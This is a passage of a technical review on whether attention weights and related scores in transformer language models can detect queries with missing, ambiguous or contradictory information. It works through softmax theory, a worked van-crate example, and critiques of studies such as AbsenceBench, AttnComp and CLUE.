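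That fix doesn't work on every dataset, however. On one where the questions exclude certain topics and all share a short instruction, leaving the instruction out of the second run reduced Qwen3 4B's result from 0.81 to 0.29. Karypis and colleagues suggest a weighted mix of the two baselines, with the weight chosen on separate data.

Underspecified queries could have the same problem. In the contradictory van problem, the conflict between 40 and 48 is in the statement, so replacing the question "How many crates did it carry?" with "N/A" leaves the conflict in place. If the conflict attracts attention regardless of the question, the subtraction will remove the effect that the researcher wants to detect. A resolved version of the same prompt is a better baseline here, preferably with a similar length and the sentences in the same order.

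### What access the scores require

All of these scores need the attention weights, so outsiders can compute them only for open-weight models. More and Pawar note that their method doesn't work on GPT-4 or Claude, whose interfaces return text and at most some token probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that vendors could compute such scores themselves.

Access to a model's parameters isn't always enough to get its attention weights. Many fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, process the attention weights in small blocks and never store the full matrix. Van Dijk had to set an option that makes the software return them. For an 8,000-token prompt, storing the full matrices for all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 131 gigabytes, at 64 million entries per head and two bytes per entry. Keeping only the rows for ten question tokens takes about 0.16 gigabytes. Scores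 that use a few attending tokens are therefore practical on long prompts, while scores that need the whole matrix, including most graph measures, are much harder to compute.

The architecture can also change what a score means. In Gemma 3, most layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, so a low lookback ratio in such a layer may mean only that the passage is outside the window. Karypis and colleagues leave those layers out. Vazhentsev and colleagues had to convert the attention output of different models into a common format before comparing them.

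## What theory predicts for missing, ambiguous and contradictory information

The softmax formula implies a different prediction about attention for each of the three defects. The derivations below cover a single head and assume that the scores (the scaled dot products) of all tokens that stay in the prompt don't change. In a real model, editing the prompt changes the vectors of later tokens from the second layer on, so an experiment could easily contradict these predictions.

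### Missing information

When someone deletes a premise, its tokens drop out of the softmax sum and the other weights still have to add up to 1. If the deleted tokens had a total weight of $m$, every surviving weight grows by the same factor:

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-m}$$

Most of the freed attention therefore goes to the remaining tokens that already had the most weight. For example, a head that responds to the morning van's capacity might, at the question, give "40" a score of 5 and the first token of the prompt a score of 2. If the only other token that matters is "64", the evening van's capacity, a selective head might give it a score of 0, while a less selective head that responds to any van's capacity might give it 4.

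| Head | Version | First token | "40" | "64" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Complete | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| | Figure missing | 0.88 | absent | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Less selective | Complete | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| | Figure missing | 0.12 | absent | 0.88 | 0.53 |

The selective head clearly signals that there is no match, because its weight moves to a token with no relevant content. The less selective head puts its weight on the wrong van. Entropy rises for the first head and falls for the second, but both end at the same value, so the final entropy can't distinguish a head with no match from one that attends to a decoy.

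A theoretical result gives a reason to expect attention weight on the first token in particular. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studied a task with one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the first. Everywhere else it must output zero. Ran-Milo proved that if a single-layer softmax model does this with a small enough error, it almost always gives the first token nearly all the attention at every position except the trigger.

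In outline, softmax attention weights must sum to 1, so a head that should contribute nothing still has to put weight on some token. If it put the weight on ordinary tokens, their value vectors would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero, and the head would then have nothing to average when the trigger arrived. The first token has no content in this task, so it can take the weight without affecting the output. For models with several layers, the guarantee is much weaker, namely that at least one layer must do this at one or more positions. With ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1, a model can solve the task without giving the first token any weight.

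The theorem doesn't quite apply to the van problem. In Ran-Milo's task, the current token determines whether the head should stay idle. In the van problem, the question is the same in both versions, but only one version's context contains a token that matches it. Ran-Milo expects the analysis to carry over to retrieving a specific earlier token, but leaves the formal treatment to future work. The theorem also assumes a model that does the task correctly, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained language model's head will go idle when it could attend to a decoy.

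Still, competition within the softmax does let a model represent an absence. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes "absence rules" in the first attention layer, where a distractor token draws attention away from another token and suppresses an output feature. In one example the distractor is "twitter", so an active feature implicitly encodes the absence of "twitter". This works only for things the head has learned to respond to.

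### AbsenceBench

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice omissions. They gave each model a document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements deleted, and asked it to list exactly what was missing. The deleted elements were lines of poems, numbers from generated sequences, or changed lines of code from GitHub pull requests (proposed edits to a program). There are 4,302 test cases, and the prompts average about 5,000 tokens.

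The score is F1, which combines the share of listed elements that are really missing with the share of missing elements that the model listed. A model that copied out the entire original would list every missing element but score only about 18 per cent.

| Model | Poetry | Numbers | Pull requests | Average | Average with gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 | not tested |
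| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 | 52.1 |

These results were strong in early 2025 but are now out of date. The leaderboard on the project page for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still has the same models at the top. In *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent rebuilt the benchmark from a written specification, and experts judged that it implemented all the metrics correctly. That suggests other researchers can reproduce the test, but it doesn't show how current models would score.

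The last column of the table shows the results when Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" in angle brackets at every gap. They also tried a row of underlines, which helped less. The average relative gain over both markers and all three models was 35.7 per cent, or about 16 points in absolute terms.

Fu and colleagues suggest that attention cannot go to a deleted line because, unlike text that is present, it leaves no key to attend to. They present this as a hypothesis in the body of the paper but call it a "fundamental limitation" in the abstract. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on checking clinical notes, treats the placeholder test as confirmation of this hypothesis.

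That seems too strong. Fu and colleagues didn't measure any attention weights. Besides supplying a key, a marker shows where each gap is, so the model only has to find the same place in the original and copy out the line. That should help whatever the cause of the difficulty. The top two models in the table also scored above 95 on number sequences without any markers, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental limit if they use ordinary attention.

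The gap may have a key. In all three domains, line breaks separate the elements, so a token sits exactly where each line is missing. Its vector can include information about the line before it, and the next line's tokens can include information about both lines. In a Hacker News thread that JnBrymn opened about the paper, one commenter made the similar point that a model could attend to the region around a gap.

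Another commenter, yorwba, pointed out that the deleted text does have keys, in the original version, and sketched how attention could find it. One head averages the vectors of the original, another averages those of the edited copy, and the model subtracts the second average from the first. If the original consists of lines A, B and C and the copy of A and C, the result is

$$\frac{A+B+C}{3} - \frac{A+C}{2} = \frac{B}{3} - \frac{A}{6} - \frac{C}{6}$$

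A later head that attends to tokens resembling this difference would pick out B. The method should get harder as the text gets longer, because each missing line in a 500-line poem contributes only 1/500 of its vector to the difference, and similar lines would blur it further. But the method shows that the architecture doesn't rule out the task. If models detect additions but miss deletions, yorwba argued, the likely reason is too little training on deletions.

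Fu and colleagues also tested additions, by inserting lines from a Harry Potter dataset into poems and pull requests. Three models found the inserted lines with an F1 of nearly 99.5 per cent in poems and at least 86.2 per cent in pull requests, far above their scores for omissions. But a model can probably spot a sentence about Harry Potter in a poem or a piece of code without comparing two documents. A fairer control would insert lines from elsewhere in the same poet's work.

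Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a run of consecutive omissions is easier to copy out than scattered ones. Part of the effect may come from the F1 score, because copying out the whole original scores 18 per cent when a tenth of the lines are missing and 67 per cent when half are.

AbsenceBench also differs from the van problem in that its prompts contain the missing text. A user who forgets to state the morning van's capacity doesn't supply a second version that includes it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the side-by-side format may make the task easier than realistic ones. But a poem can lose a line without leaving a noticeable gap, whereas "three quarters full" refers to a capacity that the reader needs. We therefore can't infer from the scores how often a model will notice a missing premise.

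*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes one way round the problem. An automated search for better prompts settled on asking the model to list what a clinical note should contain and then check each item. A model solving the van problem could also write down "capacity of the morning van" before looking for the number, which would create a token for the missing quantity. Attention from that token might show a failed search more clearly than attention from the question.

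### Attention to the first token when the context is irrelevant

If heads do fall back on the first token when nothing else is relevant, they should give it more attention as the context gets less useful. Luo, Cao and Luo (2025), in *AttnComp*, looked for this while building a filter for retrieved documents. They took questions from the HotpotQA and PopQA datasets and paired each with four sets of 20 documents: those a search system ranked 1 to 20, 41 to 60 and 81 to 100, and 20 random ones from Wikipedia. They measured the attention from the question to the first token in 16 heads of one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

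Luo and colleagues summarise the result as a rise in attention to the first token as relevance falls. In their more detailed account, however, the weight stayed fairly stable across the three retrieved sets and rose substantially only for the random documents. Documents ranked 81 to 100 are presumably still on the right subject but contain the answer less often than the top 20, so they are the closest match in this experiment to a query with a missing premise. They barely changed the weight. The van problem also stays on topic when the capacity is missing. The signal may therefore show that the context is off topic, which is much easier to detect than missing information.

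Heads also attend to the first token for reasons unrelated to a failed search. Ran-Milo describes a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on code and mostly idle on Wikipedia text. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) trace the sink in GPT-2-style models to a learned bias in the query vectors, the first layer's processing of position, and the key matrix. They add that models that lack any one of these components still develop sinks. A high weight on the first token is therefore normal, and only a change in that weight between closely matched prompts could be good evidence of a failed search. Ran-Milo also notes that models with gated attention don't show sinks, so the signal may not exist in those models.

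Even a matched comparison can mislead, because deleting any sentence raises the weight on the first token. Suppose a head gives the first token 0.60, the clause about the morning van's capacity 0.06 and the one about the evening van's 0.04. Deleting the first clause raises the first token's weight to 0.638. Deleting the second raises it to 0.625, although the problem still has the answer 30. It is better to compare the two deletions with each other. The difference of 0.013 might reflect the missing premise, and it is far smaller than the rise of 0.038 from the complete problem.

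Luo and colleagues found the untrained signal too weak for their purpose because some documents still received a lot of attention when all of them were irrelevant. They therefore trained one attention layer to attend to an instruction at the start of the prompt when no document was relevant, and used one minus the attention on that instruction as a confidence score. They trained the layer on 8,000 examples, 2,000 of which had only irrelevant documents.

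On HotpotQA, answers with a confidence below 0.1 had an average F1 of 0.13 against the correct answer, and those above 0.9 had an average of 0.91. For individual answers, the correlation between confidence and F1 was only 0.35, so confidence accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in F1. This is again a test of answer quality, and it did not test missing premises. It shows that training can make attention indicate which documents are irrelevant, but not that a model's attention already does so.

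### Ambiguity

In an ambiguous query, the ambiguous word should spread its attention over the candidates if their scores are close. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so even a modest difference can concentrate attention on one candidate. Equal scores for "morning" and "evening" give an even split, but a difference of 1 gives 0.73 to 0.27, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95 to 0.05. A mild preference for one candidate can therefore produce a pattern that looks like that of an unambiguous pronoun.

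The spread also requires both candidates to be in the prompt, which is often not the case for questions like those in AmbigQA.

Even when attention spreads, the query may have a single answer. If both vans took 40 crates, "It" would have the same two candidates, but the answer would be 30 either way. Attention at the pronoun can at best show that the reference is unclear, and whether that affects the answer depends on a later calculation.

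Attention also spreads when a question needs several pieces of evidence. Luo and colleagues compared questions answerable from one sentence or paragraph with questions that draw on several parts of a long article. In the same middle layer, 80 per cent of the attention fell on an average of 39 sentences for the first kind and 63 for the second. Attention entropy would be higher for the second kind even if none of the questions were ambiguous. A useful control for an ambiguous prompt would be one with the same number of relevant passages but only one reading.

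### Contradiction

In the contradictory van problem, "40" and "48" both match a question about the morning van's capacity. If each gets a score of 5 and the first token gets 2, the two figures receive attention weights of 0.49 each and the first token 0.02. If the head scores one figure higher, perhaps because it comes later or because the plate on the door seems a better source than the register, softmax exaggerates the difference as before. When the scores differ by 3, the lower-scoring figure gets about a twentieth of the weight, and the pattern is hard to distinguish from that of a consistent prompt.

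An even split doesn't establish a contradiction either. If the register and the plate both said 40, both figures would still match the question, and the head would still divide its weight between them. A question about the two vans' combined capacity should also divide attention between two numbers, 40 and 64, because the answer depends on both.

Agreement and conflict differ in the content that the head collects, but the attention weights can be identical in both cases. With an even split, the head adds half of one value vector to half of the other. If both vectors encode 40, the sum encodes 40, and if they disagree, the sum is a mixture. The weights can reflect the disagreement only if an earlier step has compared the figures and written the result into the vectors from which a later head computes its weights. Researchers who look for contradiction in attention should therefore include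 a prompt in which the two sources agree, and should probably expect to find little in the first few layers.

### Why one score need not track all three

The selective head's weight on the first token rises from 0.05 to 0.88 when the figure is missing and falls to 0.02 when there are two conflicting figures. If every query behaved like these examples, a detector that treats a higher weight as a sign of an underspecified query would rank all the missing-figure queries above the complete ones and all the contradictory queries below them. On a test set whose underspecified queries are split evenly between the two kinds, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, even though the weight perfectly separates each kind from the complete queries.

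Entropy has a similar weakness. It should rise when a head splits its attention evenly between contradictory statements or between a pronoun's possible referents, but hardly change when the head attends mostly to one of them. When a figure is missing, entropy could rise or fall. The best token to measure from also differs between defects. A classifier with a separate coefficient for each head could combine several of these patterns, but it would need labelled examples of every defect and could still fail on one of them despite a good overall score.

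## Experiments that compare attention on matched prompts

A researcher can test such predictions by changing one feature of a prompt and comparing the attention weights before and after. The closest experiments use an ambiguous pronoun, a story that refers to an event it never described, a false statement about a fact the model has learned, and artificial ambiguous words in the training data. None removes a necessary number from a problem or puts two conflicting numbers in one prompt, so they test the predictions only indirectly.

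### Clarifying a pronoun by adding text

*Small Language Model Helps Resolve Semantic Ambiguity of LLM Prompt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the ambiguous van problem. The team, which is not the one that tested MediQ, followed attention from the word "it" in Llama 3 8B on a single prompt.

In that prompt, Company A starts with $1,000 and Company B with $2,000. A spends $400 on marketing and transfers half of the remainder ($300) to B. B then invests 20 per cent of "it" in research and development, and the question is how much B has left. The answer is $2,240 if "it" means the transfer and $1,900 if "it" means B's original money. Huang and colleagues consider these two readings and treat the first as correct. "It" could also mean B's whole balance of $2,300, which would leave $1,840.

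Their method has a small model look for ambiguous passages, interpret them, and add the interpretation to the prompt. They compared attention with and without this addition in three ways:

- The focus ratio is the attention mass from "it" to tokens that count as the correct referent, such as "remainder". The clarification raised it in every layer, by up to eight to ten times between layers 8 and 15. Without the clarification it stayed roughly constant across layers.
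- They plotted attention entropy against the focus ratio. With the clarification, high focus went with low entropy and low focus with high entropy.
- They sorted the tokens into groups. The clarification moved attention away from the start token, which is the usual sink, and from stop words such as "of" and "is". More went to the target tokens and other content words.

The added words alone could explain most of this result, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that clarification helps the model find the right referent.

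"It" can attend only to earlier tokens, so a clarification placed after the pronoun couldn't have changed its attention weights. At least some of the added text must come before the pronoun, where it reduces the weight on the tokens already there. If the added tokens receive a total weight of $m$ and the old scores stay the same, every old weight is multiplied by $1-m$. Suppose "it" originally gives the start token 0.70 and the target 0.02. If the added text receives 0.30 and half of that goes to words that count as the target, the start token drops to 0.49 and the focus ratio rises to 0.16, about eight times its old value.

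The choice of target tokens adds to the problem. The correct referent of "it" is the $300 that B received, but the original prompt never states that amount. The "$300" in the prompt is the cost of research and development, and "remainder" refers to the $600 that A had before the transfer. A clarification that gives the amount of the transfer would add a token that "it" could not attend to in the original prompt. More attention to that token might only mean that the model uses an amount already calculated for it.

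The relationship between focus and entropy is also partly arithmetic. If a head gives 0.8 of its weight to one token out of a hundred, its entropy can't exceed 2.05 bits, compared with 6.64 bits for an even spread. High focus on a few tokens therefore limits entropy whether or not the prompt is ambiguous.

One control would add a passage of the same length that repeats the same nouns and figures but doesn't explain the pronoun. Another would add a clarification that picks the other reading. If attention then moved to B's original $2,000, we would know that the model follows clarifications, but not whether it had recognised the ambiguity before it was explained.

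A better comparison would avoid adding text. In the van problem, we can resolve the pronoun by changing three words: "A depot runs *three* vans. The morning van takes 40 crates and the evening *vans take* 64. It left three quarters full." Only the morning van is now singular, so "it" has one plausible referent, and the prompt has as many words as the ambiguous version. Attention from "it" could still differ because of the plural, but not because of length.

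Huang and colleagues also report that their method raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 61.6 to 68.6 per cent. Clarifying prompts may well be useful, but this doesn't show that the change in attention caused the improvement, since they measured attention in a different model. They could also have compared attention on a larger set of pairs, because GPT-4o-mini rewrote 200 benchmark questions in vaguer language for a test of accuracy. Those questions kept their original answers, so they are not underspecified, but comparing attention on them would show how much vague wording affects attention when the answer stays fixed.

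### Changing one word at equal length

*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses much better matched texts, taken from Dutch experiments on human readers. In one story, Megan eats a yellow pear but doesn't eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The word "again" implies that she ate an apple before, but she hasn't in the story. This resembles missing information, but the story isn't an underspecified query because it contains no question.

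Swapping the fruits in the earlier sentence gives four versions with the same number of words. The first study uses 36 such sets, or 144 texts. A second study uses 288 texts with two characters. In one, for example, the manager eats a pear and the assistant eats an apple before the manager "again" eats an apple. A third study uses "too" instead of "again". Takmaz and colleagues ran ten models, six made for Dutch and four multilingual, the largest with 9 billion parameters.

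They first measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. Each additional bit halves the probability. These are the average values for "an apple" in the first study, for a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters and one with 125 million:

| What Megan did earlier | "Again ate an apple" | GEITje 7B (bits) | GPT-Neo 125M (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate an apple, did not eat an apple | Coherent | 3.6 | 5.6 |
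| Ate an apple, did not eat a pear | Coherent | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Ate a pear, did not eat an apple | Incoherent | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Ate a pear, did not eat a pear | Incoherent | 17.4 | 13.3 |

The third version makes no more sense than the fourth, but people read it more easily because it mentions an apple, even though Megan didn't eat the apple. Psycholinguists call this a coherence illusion. The models behave similarly. GEITje's surprisal is 8.9 bits lower in the third version than in the fourth, which makes the words several hundred times more probable.

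A large part of that gap may come from repetition, since the fourth version is the only one that doesn't mention an apple beforehand. The second and third versions are a fairer comparison, because each mentions one apple and one pear. GEITje's surprisal differs by 3.9 bits between them, and GPT-Neo's by 0.9. In the second study, GEITje's difference is 3.6 bits and GPT-Neo's is 0.1. The output of GEITje, the larger model, therefore depends on who ate what, while GPT-Neo's mostly reflects which fruits the text mentions.

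Takmaz and colleagues then computed attention entropy at the trigger word for every head of the medium and large Dutch GPT-2 models and the multilingual EuroLLM 9B. Compared with the fourth version, the third had higher entropy in some heads and lower entropy in others. In the medium GPT-2, most of the heads that differed were in the second half of the layers. In EuroLLM, the largest differences were in the middle layers. The differences were smaller for the "too" texts.

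They warn that diffuse attention does not necessarily mean confusion, because a head may have to gather information from several places to process a word. The direction of the effect also varies between heads, so a detector that treated high entropy as a warning sign would be wrong about many of them.

These differences probably have nothing to do with incoherence. At "again", the model hasn't reached "apple" yet. A story in which Megan ate a pear could continue with her eating another pear, so all four versions are coherent up to that point. Up to "again", the third and fourth versions differ only in whether the earlier sentence mentions two kinds of fruit or one. The heads may be responding to that, or to the particular nouns, but they can't be responding to a mistake that comes later.

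For the same reason, the study doesn't show whether entropy or surprisal is better at detecting incoherence. The surprisal values come from the words that make the story incoherent, but the entropy values come from just before them. A fair comparison would measure attention from "apple" or from a later word.

### Energy, a score that keeps the strength of the match

A third measure in the Dutch study, called energy, does include a version computed at "apple". It comes from research on associative memory, and uses the same dot products as attention. For a query vector $q$ and $N$ earlier key vectors $k_j$, it is

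$$E = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, q \cdot k_j} + \frac{1}{2}\lVert q\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\beta}\log N + \frac{1}{2}M^2$$

where $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$ and $M$ is the length of the longest key vector. The sum in the first term is the denominator of the softmax formula.

Energy is relevant to missing information because it depends on the softmax denominator, which shows whether the best match was good or poor. Attention weights don't show this, since they always sum to 1. In the van problem, removing the morning van's capacity raised entropy in the selective head and lowered it in the less selective one, but the natural logarithm of the denominator fell in both, from 5.05 to 2.13 in the selective head and from 5.35 to 4.13 in the other. Deleting any token lowers the denominator, however, so experiments that measure energy also need a control prompt with an irrelevant figure deleted.

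The results don't yet support energy as a detector. Takmaz and colleagues expected a good match to give low energy, but at "apple", the coherent version with two apples had the highest energy of the four versions and the one with two pears had the lowest. They suggest that the energy is high because "apple" matches several keys at once. In the formula, each extra match makes the sum larger and the energy lower, so the explanation only works if one of the other terms outweighs that decrease.

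The version with two apples also had higher energy than the version with two pears at "again", especially in later layers. Both texts are coherent at that point, so the difference must come from the nouns. Using "again ate a pear" as the ending in half of the sets would help cancel out such effects.

### What the Dutch heads contribute

Takmaz and colleagues also tested whether the heads with the largest entropy differences affect the output. They set the value vectors of 25 heads in the medium GPT-2 to zero, which removes what the heads contribute but leaves their attention weights unchanged. Surprisal changed in all four versions of the "too" texts but only in the first three versions of the "again" texts.

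They conclude that the heads probably track links to earlier events, including illusory ones. Simple copying would explain the "again" result equally well. Heads that make repeated words more likely would matter in the first three versions, which mention an apple earlier, but would have nothing to copy in the fourth. Switching off 25 random heads would also help show how specific the effect is.

### Similar attention, different answers

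*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about code generation. For example, it tests whether models still use a Python function after being told that it no longer exists. But its attention maps come from two sets of factual questions, about world capitals and Olympic gold medallists. A prompt might state that Dili is the capital of a country other than East Timor and then ask for that country's capital. Such a prompt contradicts what the model learned in training (a context-memory conflict) but doesn't contradict itself.

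The models were Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Bae and colleagues presented each false statement plainly, as a recent change, as an announcement by the country's president, or as both. They collected 870 replies for each combination of model and wording. For the capitals, the table shows how they describe the attention maps and how often the model gave the false capital as its answer:

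| Wording of the false statement | Attention to the false capital | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Clear in all models | 47.7% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Recent change | Clear in all models | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| President's announcement | Little, mostly on "The" instead | 16.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Both | Little, mostly on "The" instead | 13.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

With the plain wording, all three models attended to the false capital, but the smallest gave it as the answer about a hundred times as often as the largest. The 1B model attended to the false capital in the wording about the recent change and hardly at all in the wording about the president's announcement, but it gave the false capital more often with the announcement. On the Olympics questions, the models tended to attend to the wrong words but still gave the name from the prompt in 65 to 100 per cent of replies. Bae and colleagues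 conclude that these maps offer little insight into how models decide what to emphasise.

Sink effects may account for some of the mismatch. The president's announcements begin with "The", so attention to that word may just be attention to the start of the text. The statements about a recent change begin with the false capital, so heavy attention to it could have the same cause. But the plain statements also begin with "The", and the false capital still received attention in them, so sinks can't be the whole explanation.

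A second group of maps fits the answers better. Bae and colleagues made these by taking the largest weight from any head in each layer. They found that attention to "Dili" grew in the deeper layers under the plain wording but not under the others. However, they discuss only one example for each wording, and in these maps a single head is enough to make a word stand out. Linear probes on the same models' internal vectors predicted whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory, so the vectors contained this information even though the first maps didn't show it.

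The data would allow a better comparison, because they include 237 true statements about capitals as well as the 871 false ones. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Dili", for example, differ in only one word. Attention to "Paris" in the true statement would show how much of the attention to "Dili" in the false one is simply due to its being the name of a capital.

### Entropy in the MLP layers

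In each layer of a transformer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows the attention heads and processes the vector at each position separately. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, found an effect of ambiguity in the MLPs. They trained three small GPT-2 models from scratch on each of 50 versions of two collections of text, one of recipes and one of children's stories. Two versions were unmodified. In the rest, between 1 and 50 artificial words each replaced a pair of real words, either everywhere the real words occurred or in half of those places.

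Some of the artificial words had two unrelated meanings, such as "structalade" for both "structure" and "marmalade". Others were more general terms, such as "papango" for both "mango" and "papaya". Regneri and colleagues call these general terms underspecified, but a word like "papango" makes a query underspecified in this report's sense only if the answer depends on which fruit it means.

Of the properties examined in the models' weight matrices, only the Von Neumann entropy of the first MLP matrix changed steadily with the number of artificial words, mostly in the middle layers. This is the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, and it measures how evenly the matrix uses the available directions.

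Despite its name, this quantity differs from attention entropy, which changes with the prompt. It is the entropy of a weight matrix, which is fixed after training. It is therefore the same for ambiguous and clear queries and can't be used to detect anything about a particular query.

The result is also uncertain. It was significant only for the recipes, and Regneri and colleagues call it preliminary. They tried several measures, which makes it easier to find a trend by chance. Entropy also rose with both kinds of artificial word, so the cause may be new vocabulary rather than ambiguity. An experiment could test this by replacing each of 50 ordinary words with its own invented word, which would add new vocabulary without ambiguity.

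A second test, by Regneri and colleagues, is closer to a matched-prompt experiment. They compared the model's internal vector at the end of sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one" with the vector at the end of versions that finish "like the other marmalade". In the middle layers, this clarification moved the vector towards that of a sentence about marmalade. For general words such as "papango", naming one of the fruits made almost no difference.

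The added word is also a problem here. A sentence that contains "marmalade" could resemble another sentence about marmalade even if the model never inferred the meaning of "structalade". The general words are a partial control, because naming a fruit doesn't produce the same shift. But Regneri and colleagues point out that "papango" was already similar to both fruits, which left less room for a shift.

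The study gives a modest reason not to rely on attention weights alone. If the model stores the alternative meanings of a word in its MLPs, it could select one without visibly changing its attention weights. Information about "marmalade" would still need attention to reach another position, because an MLP works on one position at a time. The weights might show that this information moved, but not what the MLP did with it.

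### Why sensitivity to an edit is not recognition

A difference in attention between two prompts shows only that some heads are sensitive to the edit, and even an edit that doesn't affect the answer can produce one. For example, changing the evening van's capacity from 64 to 65 leaves the answer at 30 but will still change many of the later attention weights, if only slightly.

The difference in attention needs to be larger or more consistent for edits that create a defect than for similar edits that don't, across many different problems. Even a consistent result could have a simpler explanation, as with the Dutch heads that may distinguish one kind of fruit from two. It would be more plausible that the heads detect when information is missing if the same ones responded to missing weights, dates and prices in problems with different wording.

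That would still be only the weakest grade of recognition, because the researcher has edited the prompt rather than the signal itself. Bae and colleagues' results show that a model's attention to a statement may reveal little about whether the model will use it.

Finding no difference in attention would also be hard to interpret, because the model might detect that the query is underspecified in a way the chosen score doesn't capture, for instance through the value vectors or the MLPs.

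Matched pairs also make detection look easier than it is. In a pair, each prompt has its own baseline, but a user normally sends only one version. Suppose that a head's entropy is always 0.2 bits higher on the ambiguous version than on the clear one. The sign of the difference would then identify the ambiguous version in every pair. But if entropy also varies between unrelated prompts, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 bit, the AUROC for prompts scored on their own is

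$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.56$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is barely better than guessing. For an AUROC of 0.9, the difference would have to be about 1.8 bits.

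## Detecting underspecified queries from attention maps

Attention is useful for detection if a system can use it to classify a single new query without a matched prompt for comparison. An ideal test would score prompts with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information by attention to the context and by output-based uncertainty, then compare the AUROCs. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest systems address narrower problems, such as an instruction that fits two objects in a picture, a vague word in a software requirement, or a passage that contradicts the model's memory. A reliable detector would be most useful for ambiguous questions, where *Why Don't You Know?* found that output-based uncertainty can be misleadingly low.

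### Ambiguous instructions to a robot

If there are two apples on a table, "get the apple" doesn't tell a robot which one to pick up. Abrini and Chetouani (2026), in *CLUE*, built a detector for such instructions from PaliGemma 2, a model with 3 billion parameters that processes images and text together. It works as follows:

1. PaliGemma divides the image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and treats each patch as a token. The words of the instruction follow.
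2. At layer 14, about halfway through the model, the detector takes each head's attention weights from the instruction's words to the 1,024 patches. It rescales them to sum to 1 over the image and averages them over all words and heads.
3. It arranges the averages as a 32 by 32 map and stretches the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
4. A small convolutional neural network (CNN), a classifier that looks for local patterns in images, turns the map into a probability that the instruction is ambiguous.

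In one example, "detect the apple" produced attention peaks over both apples, while "detect the red apple" produced a peak over only one. Theory predicts this spread for an ambiguous word when both candidates are in the prompt. PaliGemma also lets the words of an instruction attend to each other in both directions, so a later "on the right" can affect how the model processes "apple".

The training data came from 2,000 simulated tabletop scenes, each with at least two similar objects. Ambiguous instructions named the duplicated object, and clear ones named a unique object. Abrini and Chetouani added 1,847 pairs of images and instructions from an older dataset and kept 15 per cent of the roughly 4,000 pairs for testing. They tested transfer on 100 real photographs, each with one ambiguous and one clear instruction.

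They compared the CNN with versions of PaliGemma that they fine-tuned to answer "yes" or "no". Some used the word "detect", which PaliGemma already associates with locating objects, and others used a new command, "disambiguate". All the PaliGemma versions below use only the first half of the layers. F1 here measures how well each detector picks out the ambiguous instructions.

| Detector | Accuracy, test set | F1, test set | Accuracy, real photos | F1, real photos |
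|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN on attention maps, "detect" | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.732 | 0.765 |
| Yes or no, "detect" | 0.729 | 0.683 | 0.674 | 0.713 |
| Yes or no, "disambiguate" | 0.874 | 0.876 | 0.763 | 0.798 |
| Yes or no, "disambiguate", more layers fine-tuned | 0.912 | 0.907 | 0.826 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 3 27B, no fine-tuning | 0.609 | 0.699 | 0.479 | 0.589 |
| Gemma 3 4B, no fine-tuning | 0.487 | 0.655 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

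With "detect", the attention maps gave clearly better results than a written yes or no. With "disambiguate", the written answer was slightly better than the CNN, by about 14 of 600 test instructions and 6 of 200 on the photographs. Fine-tuning more layers widened this gap. CLUE's advantage over an earlier system, AmbResVLM, also comes from the yes-or-no version with more layers fine-tuned, which doesn't use the attention detector. It reached an F1 of 0.750 on real scenes, against 0.59 for AmbResVLM.

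The attention maps of the "disambiguate" versions looked like noise. Abrini and Chetouani consider this a drawback because a user can't see which objects caused the confusion. It also means a model can detect ambiguity well without two peaks in its averaged attention, so a map without them is weak evidence that the model missed the ambiguity.

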